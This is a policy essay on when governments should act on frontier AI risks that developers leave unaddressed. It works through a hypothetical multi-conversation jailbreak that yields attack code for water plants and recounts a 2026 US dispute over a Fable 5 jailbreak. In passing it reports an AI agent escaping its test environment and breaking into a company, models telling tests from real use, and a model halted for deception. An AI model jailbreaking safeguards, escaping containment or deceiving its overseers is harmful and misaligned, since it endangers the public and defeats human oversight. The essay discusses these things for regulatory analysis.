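# When government should step in on frontier AI risks that a developer has not addressed

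## What does it mean for a developer to leave a safety risk unaddressed?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means a single model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and computer code, producing images or operating a computer. A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides on its use and release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies develop frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known in the United States.

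Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights are published, so anyone with enough computing power can run them and nobody can recall them. Developers can also use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is usually called internal deployment.

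The risks fall into three main kinds. A model could give someone without expert training the instructions needed to make a biological or chemical weapon. It could find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, which would make cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids easier. Its operators could also lose control of it, meaning that it acts outside the limits they set and they cannot promptly stop it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds a fourth risk, the automation of AI research itself. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined more strictly as a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The German broadcaster DW reported that in July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into the start-up Hugging Face.

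Developers respond to these dangers with safeguards, measures such as filters, limits on who may use a model, and monitoring that make the model less likely to cause harm. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and Bengio and colleagues note that users sometimes manage this just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards; twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025. When a company sets and enforces its own rules, this is called self-regulation. Some developers also use a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests their models or checks their safety claims.

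An industry-wide commitment is a pledge that several developers make jointly and that carries no penalty of its own for a breach. One example is the accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September 2026. AP describes it as voluntary, with internal and external auditors among its main measures (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Intervention is any government measure that binds or pressures a developer.

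A developer leaves a safety risk unaddressed when it knows of a serious risk, or has heard of it from someone else, and has not reduced it to an acceptable level in a reasonable time. The case for government intervention is clearest for such risks.

### Knowledge, seriousness and time

Most of that definition is open to argument, and it helps to split it into three tests: who knew about the risk, how serious it was, and what the developer did about it and by when.

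It can be hard to say when a developer knows about a risk, because a tester may see a failure in March that the head of safety hears of in April and the chief executive never hears of. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this question by setting deadlines that run from discovery. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would also give a company 15 days from when it "becomes aware". A company can therefore avoid triggering the deadline by not looking for problems.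 California partly addresses this by also letting members of the public report incidents, so officials may hear of a problem even if the developer does not admit to knowing about it.

California's legislators set a very high bar for seriousness. They defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They excluded information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, unless that other source is a foundation model (the broad class that includes frontier models). A developer therefore cannot use the exception merely by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer.

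Even a grave risk may be at an "acceptable level". The most explicit definition of that term comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If this means multiplying probability by damage, a one-in-10,000 chance of a billion-dollar loss counts as $100,000, which almost any commercial model would earn back. A one-in-ten chance counts as $100 million. The result therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. Bengio and colleagues warn that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

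Whether a developer has left a risk unaddressed also depends on how long it has had to act. California's 15-day deadline applies only to reporting, and the statute sets no deadline for the repair. A reasonable time depends on what the developer could have done in the meantime, since a crude block on one topic may take days while retraining takes months. For an open-weight model, the only reasonable time to fix a risk is before publication, because later repairs won't reach copies that other people hold. Internal deployment also calls for earlier action, because the risk can begin before any customer sees the model. For that reason, large developers in California must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

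### One flaw, four cases

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells access to a frontier model. On March 1, an outside security researcher sends the company transcripts of her conversations with the model. She reports that the model refuses to write an attack on the control software of water-treatment plants, but will produce the code piece by piece if she spreads the request over several conversations.

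Larkfield may dispute the severity of the flaw. Its engineers repeat her steps, get the same code, and find that it works only against a version of the software that the manufacturer replaced years ago. The company replies that the flaw is minor and makes no changes. It may well be right, but an authority cannot tell until someone other than Larkfield tries the code on the software that plants run. That test would settle most of the dispute. The public argument over Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 was of this type. The government was concerned about a reported jailbreak, while Anthropic, as the legal journal Just Security recounts, called the flaws minor and common to other models.

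The developer may instead accept the risk. In this case, Larkfield's engineers find that the code works against plants now in service. A filter strict enough to stop it would also block the security firms that pay Larkfield to find such holes before criminals do, so management decides to live with the danger. More testing would not help, because Larkfield and its critics agree on the facts but disagree about whether the tradeoff is a good one and whether Larkfield should have been the one to decide.

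A third possibility is that the company postpones the fix. It agrees that the flaw is serious and schedules the repair for its next model, due in September. Retraining a model may reasonably take six months, but that is a long time to leave a water plant open to attack. If Larkfield blocks the topic in the first week, or limits it to customers whose identity it has checked, the repair is still late but the risk is already lower. If it does neither, the risk counts as unaddressed well before September, even though a repair is scheduled.

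Finally, Larkfield may never have looked for the flaw. The researcher's message lands in a general inbox and nobody tries her steps. This still meets the definition, because she had told the company. But if she had never written, and Larkfield had never tested its model against industrial software, it could truthfully say that it knew of no such flaw, and the definition would no longer fit. A rule based only on that definition would favor the companies that test least. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. Developers still largely decide how hard to look, because they write the framework and choose its thresholds.

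Real episodes can move between these cases. A company may dispute a flaw in March, concede it in April and then postpone the repair. It also has a reason to present its position as a dispute, because calling a flaw minor is less damaging than admitting that it weighed a danger to the public and let it stand. An authority would often need the company's internal records as well as its public reply to tell which case it is dealing with.

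### What a government can do about it

Governments have seven kinds of measure available, in rough order of force:

1. A request, which the developer may refuse. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, with a 30-day window for government access. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, points out that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory license.
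2. A demand for information, which the developer must answer. California's incident reports belong here, as does the power to subpoena documents and testimony that the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security.
3. Testing, in which officials or a third-party evaluator examine the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a legal duty on developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and to show how they have reduced them.
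4. An order to fix, which identifies the defect and sets a deadline while the rest of the model stays in use. The developer might have to disable one capability, for instance, or move some operations back to an earlier version.
5. A restriction of access, which shuts out some users or some uses. The export controls of June 2026 were meant to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, though the company could not separate its users in that way and, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), switched both off worldwide.
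6. A halt. The developer must stop releasing the model, running it or training it, and the order may extend to internal deployment.
7. A fine. Under the FRONTIER Act a company that defied an emergency order would face up to $10 million for each day of each violation.

The fine comes last because an authority can impose it for a breach of any binding measure earlier in the list, although a fine does not by itself make a model safer. An authority does not have to use the measures in order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order even where a repair was available, but would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first.

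The government's choice of response to Larkfield would depend on the case. If the company disputes the flaw, independent testing would help. If it has accepted the flaw, testing would do little, and only an order to fix it or a restriction would change anything. If it has postponed the repair, officials might keep the September date and restrict the dangerous use until then. If it never looked for the problem, officials would have to start with information and testing, because nobody would know yet what to fix. If Larkfield had published the model's weights, a restriction or a halt would bind the company but would not stop the copies others had downloaded.

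### Coverage threshold, trigger and standard of proof

People who argue about when government should use these powers often confuse three things. A coverage threshold determines which developers or models a rule applies to. A trigger is the finding or event that permits or obliges government to act in a particular case. The standard of proof is how certain the authority must be that the trigger has been met.

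The FRONTIER Act is a convenient example because it keeps the three separate. It is not law, and the July text may change. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the bill was being revised and that the new full text was not yet public (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

In the July version of the bill, emergency orders can apply to developers of models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations. Further duties begin at higher thresholds, set by revenue and spending. An order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which can be present or impending, with the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion as in California. The standard of proof rises in stages. A preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order, which lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding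 with its factual basis. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order, though the bill's list of definitions does not include "adequate".

If Larkfield used twice the threshold amount of computing power, the bill would cover it, but that wouldn't be evidence that its model is dangerous. A model below the threshold could be more dangerous, and California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Whether the trigger is present depends on what the attack code could do. Poisoning one city's water might well injure more than 50 people, but shutting down a single rural plant for a day probably would not. The researcher's transcripts might support a preliminary determination, but a final order would presumably need a test on real control software.

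The wording of a trigger can matter as much as its numbers. The FRONTIER Act counts help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. California's list of weapons includes only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and its clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, California's definition would not cover a person who got attack code from Larkfield's model and used it himself, however many people he hurt.

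Lawmakers can also change only one of the three. Anthropic's June proposal would set the computing threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and combine it with a test of revenue or research spending, as Quartz (2026) reported. The AI Kill Switch Act changes the trigger, so that the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after determining that an incident had occurred. Some of the incidents it lists, such as a system's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down, require no injury or damage. The draft bill that Anthropic has since taken to lawmakers has the same harm figures as the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department could not stop a model on its own finding. It would have to persuade a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

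## Why should government act when a company does not?

The usual case for intervention includes five claims about a developer that has left a serious risk unaddressed. Most of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. The company could not pay for the largest harms. It would lose customers to rivals if it held back a model for repairs. Outsiders cannot see the danger well enough to press for action. Nobody has given a private firm the authority to accept such a risk on the public's behalf. Some of these claims are stronger than others, and the case does not depend on all of them.

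### Who bears the harm

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Larkfield, the invented company whose model will write attack code for water-treatment plants, has contracts with its customers but not with the people who drink the water. Customers have some power to protect themselves. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that customers who fully understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to remove those dangers even without any law. A town that buys nothing from Larkfield can't influence the company this way.

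An accident would also hurt the company that caused it. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It added that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a backlash and sweeping regulation affecting the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Fear of that backlash gives a company a reason to be careful, but the company that causes the accident would suffer only part of the backlash. Its competitors would suffer the rest, and the damage to them is also an externality.

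Outsiders also share in the benefits. If a model helps to find a new medicine, patients may gain far more than the developer earns. The externality argument therefore implies that a company's profits are a poor guide to whether a given risk is worth taking, not that companies release every model too early.

### What the company stands to lose

Suppose Larkfield, a company with assets of $10 billion, could repair its model for $500 million. Without the repair, there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm. The repair would remove that chance.

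The expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the repair would leave society $500 million better off. But Larkfield can lose at most the $10 billion it has, so its expected liability is 1% of that, or $100 million. A company that counted only these costs would save $400 million by leaving the flaw alone. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full.

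Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, analyzed the general problem. In an earlier working version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the company chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is spending on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The probability that victims sue is q, the harm is h, and the company's assets are y. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since the company cannot pay more than it has. Society would want to minimize x + p(x) × h instead. The two sums match only if victims are certain to sue and the company can pay in full.

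In the Larkfield calculation, the company was certain to be sued. If investigators had only an even chance of tracing the attack code to Larkfield's model, the company's expected liability would drop from $100 million to $50 million. Courts can raise damages to compensate, and under Shavell's formula they would double the award when an injurer escapes liability half the time. But doubling a $100 billion award would not increase the amount that a company with only $10 billion could pay.

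Shavell also worked through a numerical example in which accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The regulator cannot tell the more dangerous parties from the safer ones, so it sets one minimum level of spending on care for all of them. With regulation alone, the best minimum is $86.12.

| Assets | Chance of a suit | Better tool if used alone | Best minimum when liability also applies |
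|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When parties can pay for most of the harm they cause and will probably be sued, the threat of liability makes many of them spend more than the required minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower. In the last row, liability is so weak that adding it to regulation changes nothing. Shavell generally advises using both, but a company in Larkfield's position is close to the case in the last row.

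Ten billion dollars is a low figure for the largest developers, though. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the example, any company with more than $50 billion would find the repair worth paying for if victims were sure to sue. Some of Anthropic's cash may already be committed, since the company has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But its owners would also lose the business, which media estimates value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A 1% chance of losing $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $15 billion, thirty times the cost of the repair. The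 limited-assets argument is therefore weak for a thriving company that expects an accident to ruin it and much stronger for smaller developers, while untraceable harm is a problem whatever the developer's size.

Some defenders of liability would close the gap with insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier developers could meet about $20 billion in damages, which insurers could feasibly cover in whole or in large part. A policy of that size would raise the amount at stake for Larkfield from $10 billion to $30 billion. The expected payout would be $300 million, still less than the $500 million cost of the repair. Even that figure assumes that the insurer can see how careful Larkfield is. Shavell notes that premiums reward care only if the insurer can observe it, and that otherwise insurance tends to weaken the incentive. Anthropic told investors that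 the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, as International Business Times reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

Government could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay. For Larkfield's flaw that would mean at least $50 billion, which would shut out almost every new company.

### Competition, hidden risks and consent

Suppose next that Larkfield and a rival each need three months to repair the same flaw. If both wait, neither loses many customers, but if only one waits, it loses $2 billion in sales to the other. Each then has a reason to release its model whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. A rule that binds both companies would keep either from losing those sales by waiting. A joint pledge could in principle do the same, but without penalties for breaking it, each company would still have a reason to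 release early.

Competition discourages caution, and Anthropic's plans fit this account fairly well. According to thezvi's reading of the share filing, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. OpenAI's recent conduct is a counterexample, showing that a company can still choose caution despite competition. According to the journalist Sanger (2026), it stopped work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model showed high levels of what the company calls deception.

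Customers, investors and courts can push a company toward caution only if they know about the danger. Shavell argues that liability works well when victims can easily see how the harm came about, while regulation has the advantage when the state must make an effort to find out. People who drink the water cannot tell that a model will write code to poison it. The outside researcher knew only because she spent hours trying to get the model to do so. Sanger observes that almost all the recent cases of AI agents misbehaving were discovered after they happened.

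Developers may also miss hidden risks in their own models. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors it could not guarantee that it would correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. Hidden risks are therefore a better reason for government to demand information and testing than to issue orders immediately.

The argument about authority would hold even if Larkfield were rich, well informed and free of rivals. Its managers answer to shareholders, so if they decide to accept the danger, the people who drink the water have no say. Sanger compares this with other industries, where drug companies cannot approve their own medicines and Boeing cannot certify its own planes. But the argument establishes only who should decide. An elected government might accept the same flaw or use its powers arbitrarily, so moving the decision to government does not guarantee a safer result.

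### Starting with cooperation

A government that accepts these arguments still has to decide when to intervene and how forcefully. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gave an answer that regulators in many countries have since adopted. The book rejected both punishment and gentle persuasion as general policies, though each had supporters at the time. A company that cares only about money will exploit a regulator that never punishes, while a regulator that mostly punishes will insult the managers who meant to comply and will spend its budget in court.

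Ayres and Braithwaite's alternative is tit for tat, a strategy from game theory. The authority starts by cooperating, punishes the company when it stops cooperating, and cooperates again once the company complies. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, where most cases should end. Above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a license and, at the top, permanent loss of the license. A second pyramid, for whole industries, starts with self-regulation and moves up to rules that companies write and the state enforces, then to direct regulation with punishment at officials' discretion, and finally to direct regulation with automatic punishment.

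The middle steps matter because a regulator with only one drastic sanction can rarely use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible except after an extraordinary offense. Companies know this, so they discount the threat. An authority that could only shut down Larkfield's entire model, including all its harmless uses, would have the same trouble using that power to address a single flaw.

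This approach supports government action when a company fails to act, because the company could otherwise gain from delay. Ayres and Braithwaite adopt Langbein and Kerwin's point that a company that expects to negotiate over compliance often does best by holding out, since it saves money in the meantime and may win concessions. If each refusal brings a heavier sanction, holding out stops being profitable. The authority can therefore escalate when Larkfield ignores a request to fix its model, without first proving bad faith. If Larkfield then fixes the flaw, the authority should ease the pressure.

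The evidence for responsive regulation is suggestive. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which could take over banks or stop production on oil rigs but almost never used those powers. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals better than others. Braithwaite, in *responsive regulation*, lists later work as evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, but he helped invent the approach and chose the studies himself.

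Escalating sanctions step by step fails when the harm cannot be undone. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) argues that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may have to go straight to the higher levels of enforcement. Tit for tat punishes a company in one round for what it did in the round before, so a heavier sanction comes too late once an attacker has poisoned a city's water or Larkfield has published the model's weights. Escalation can also take too long. If the authority allows 30 days after a warning and 60 more after a fine, an attacker who has the code gets three months to use it.

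Baldwin and Black add that competition and industry culture often influence companies more than regulators do. A fine of a few million dollars would matter little next to the $2 billion in sales that Larkfield could lose by waiting. It makes sense for the government to start with a request when a flaw is serious but the damage is limited. If the harm would be irreversible, the government would do better to restrict the dangerous use first, then relax the restriction as the company shows evidence that it has fixed the flaw.

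### The case made for frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and detailed case for regulating frontier models in particular. Its authors came from universities, research institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not every author endorsed every claim. The paper argues that these models need their own rules for three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards.

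"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) says self-regulation is an important first step but is unlikely to give enough protection. It proposes a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a means of enforcing the standards, such as a licensing system or an authority with power to penalize violations. It also warns that overregulation could stifle innovation.

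In 2023 the case for government action rested largely on a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, but that it would be prudent for regulators to assume the next generation might. By the fall of 2026, supporters could point to AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the Biden administration's 2023 voluntary agreement with AI companies, told Sanger that the people who drafted it already knew that pledges alone would not be enough. He thinks the advances since then make it even clearer that the federal government must act again. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic, one of the companies new rules would cover.

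*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws a different conclusion from unpredictability. It argues that prevention rules will miss some harms because those harms emerge only after people put a system to use. It favors stronger liability, such as presuming that a system was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. This would help victims who cannot show what went wrong inside a model, making the developer more likely to pay. In Larkfield's case it could raise the chance of paying to 100%, but the company would still have only $10 billion to pay with. Stronger liability and advance rules therefore work better together, as Shavell's model would suggest.

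### Knowledge, incumbents and foreign rivals

Officials usually know less about a model than the people who built it. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell treats knowledge as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation, along with the ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative costs. His model of regulation assumes that officials cannot tell companies apart, so they demand too much of the safer ones and too little of the more dangerous. That assumption fits thousands of small workshops better than a handful of frontier developers, because an authority could examine each developer separately. Officials may also know things that a company does not, such as an intelligence agency's discovery that a foreign group was preparing to attack water plants.

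The objection is still strong where government lacks technical staff. Sanger writes that the US institute meant to test new models has been a "bit player" in current debates, while Britain's is far larger and more powerful. Without people able to run the tests, an authority has to trust either the developer or its critics. Even a well-staffed authority would usually do better to identify the defect and let the developer choose how to fix it, since the developer's engineers know the model best.

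Another worry is that rules protect the companies that help write them. Testing and paperwork take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a start-up's, and limits on open-weight models would remove some of the large companies' cheapest competition. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of the developers' calls to slow down "very suspicious", because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American companies on price.

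Both critics believe that at least some of the developers' safety concerns are genuine, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it would profit. Von Thun objects to companies deciding what counts as safe, not to regulation itself. He points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Lawmakers can protect start-ups by exempting companies below a certain size, but this would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Ayres and Braithwaite saw a similar danger in their own approach, because a regulator that cooperates closely with an industry may end up serving it. They proposed giving citizens' groups a role in the process as a check.

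Opponents of regulation also argue that restraint at home would let China take the lead, and the Trump administration has made this argument. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until early 2026, said the voluntary accord of September was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. Sanger thinks he is right about the wait. When President Xi visited Washington that month, the only concrete agreement on AI was a plan for experts from the two countries to start talking. But Sacks did not compare the accord with a domestic law, which Congress can pass without waiting for a treaty.

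How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on what the government orders. A September report from Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware, put the lead of the best closed American models over open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese, at just over four months. A three-month halt across the American industry could use up most of that. Demanding Larkfield's test records, or blocking one topic while its engineers worked on a repair, would use up almost none of it. The benefit of an order also depends on foreign models. If anyone could download a Chinese model that wrote the same attack code, restricting Larkfield's would inconvenience its customers and protect hardly anyone.

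## Why did the US government restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5, and administration officials say Anthropic dismissed their concerns about it. Anthropic says the flaw was minor, and a source close to the company says it never refused to fix anything. The company switched both models off for everyone, and the department withdrew its controls on June 30. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

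### The executive order and the launch

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce letter. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The signed order gave officials until August 1 to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

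By the same date, officials had to design the order's voluntary review of new models. A developer could ask whether its model qualified and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get early access. The government's 30-day access window would come before those partners received the model, so the public might wait longer. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets classified criteria. It also warned that voluntary programs with many participants tend to become expectations.

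The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), left the government a stronger option. Its disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Those powers include the Commerce Department's authority to require export licenses.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, more than seven weeks before the framework was due. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had tested Fable's safeguards before launch with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute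 and private organizations, for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, though Anthropic thought that someone eventually would.

According to multiple sources who spoke to Fox Business, the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

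### From the letter to the release

Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. After Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards, the White House learned of it, reportedly from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. An Amazon spokesperson told Fox Business only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

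The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so access stopped worldwide. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

Company staff and officials then held daily talks. On June 26, Lutnick lifted Mythos 5's license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's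 Mythos* (2026).

Fable 5 stayed unavailable, even though Mythos 5 had the weaker safeguards. Officials could vet a list of institutions for Mythos 5, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on the filters that Amazon's researchers had got past.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. The Indian Express (2026) reported that, in a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. These commitments are so broad that the two sides could easily disagree about whether Anthropic was keeping them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organizations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide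 after a two-week government ban*.

### Two accounts of June 12

The government's side of the story comes mainly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, the former AI czar. Anthropic has published its own account, and people close to the company have added to it anonymously.

| | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | It opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 and could make a cyber weapon work | It exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models also find |
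| What did the government ask for? | A fix, or withdrawal of the model | Withdrawal of Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details in the first call |
| How did the company respond? | It brushed off the concerns and refused | It refused no fix, and its executives contacted the White House within 15 minutes |
| Why did the order follow? | It was a last resort against a company that put a consumer product ahead of safety | The government misunderstood the flaw and overreacted |

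The letter is the best-documented part of the story because Bloomberg obtained and published it. The phone calls before it are the least documented, and no public evidence establishes what Anthropic's executives said that afternoon. The 90-minute request, the 15-minute response and the denial that Anthropic refused a fix all come from an unnamed source close to the company. The claim that Anthropic brushed officials off comes from a source equally hard to check. Sacks put his name to the accusation that Anthropic refused, but he was no longer in government.

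Anthropic's complaint that it received no details is true of the letter and, according to its source, of the first call. But by the time the company published its statement that night, it had heard verbal evidence from the government, watched a demonstration and read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that the model had also, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company had left out of its first statement. When Anthropic ran the same tests on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, at least eight, could reproduce the exploit code.

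Anthropic ran those tests itself, and outside support for them is limited. The company says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extremely strong. According to an article by Elly Rostoum for CEPA, a Washington research institute, the cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris read the research at Anthropic's invitation and concluded that the export controls were harming American cybersecurity. The public evidence on the flaw's severity favors Anthropic, partly because the government has published none.

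A flaw that makes a cyber weapon work is serious, and a company that refuses to act on it has left it unaddressed. But even if Sacks is right, officials gave the developer very little time, going from phone calls to a worldwide license requirement within a day. That speed would be reasonable if an attack were imminent or the damage impossible to undo. Because the flaw was disputed, the obvious next step was an independent test, which the government could have had CAISI run. It could have asked for a short pause in the meantime.

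Two other explanations for the order have circulated. The first is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this account had a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. The second, reported separately by Semafor, is that the US was concerned Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely tied to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Either concern would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 when the jailbreak was of Fable 5.

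The other possible explanation is hostility toward Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. But his reaction does not show why Commerce issued them, and two weeks later the administration also held back an OpenAI model.

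### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department's export rules, the Export Administration Regulations. The department normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before making a new rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can avoid that delay by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, after which the company needs a license for a particular kind of export. The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

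One of the two provisions Lutnick cited in his letter, the regulation 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers exports that would serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. His order was much wider and applied to nearly everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, including people from allied countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

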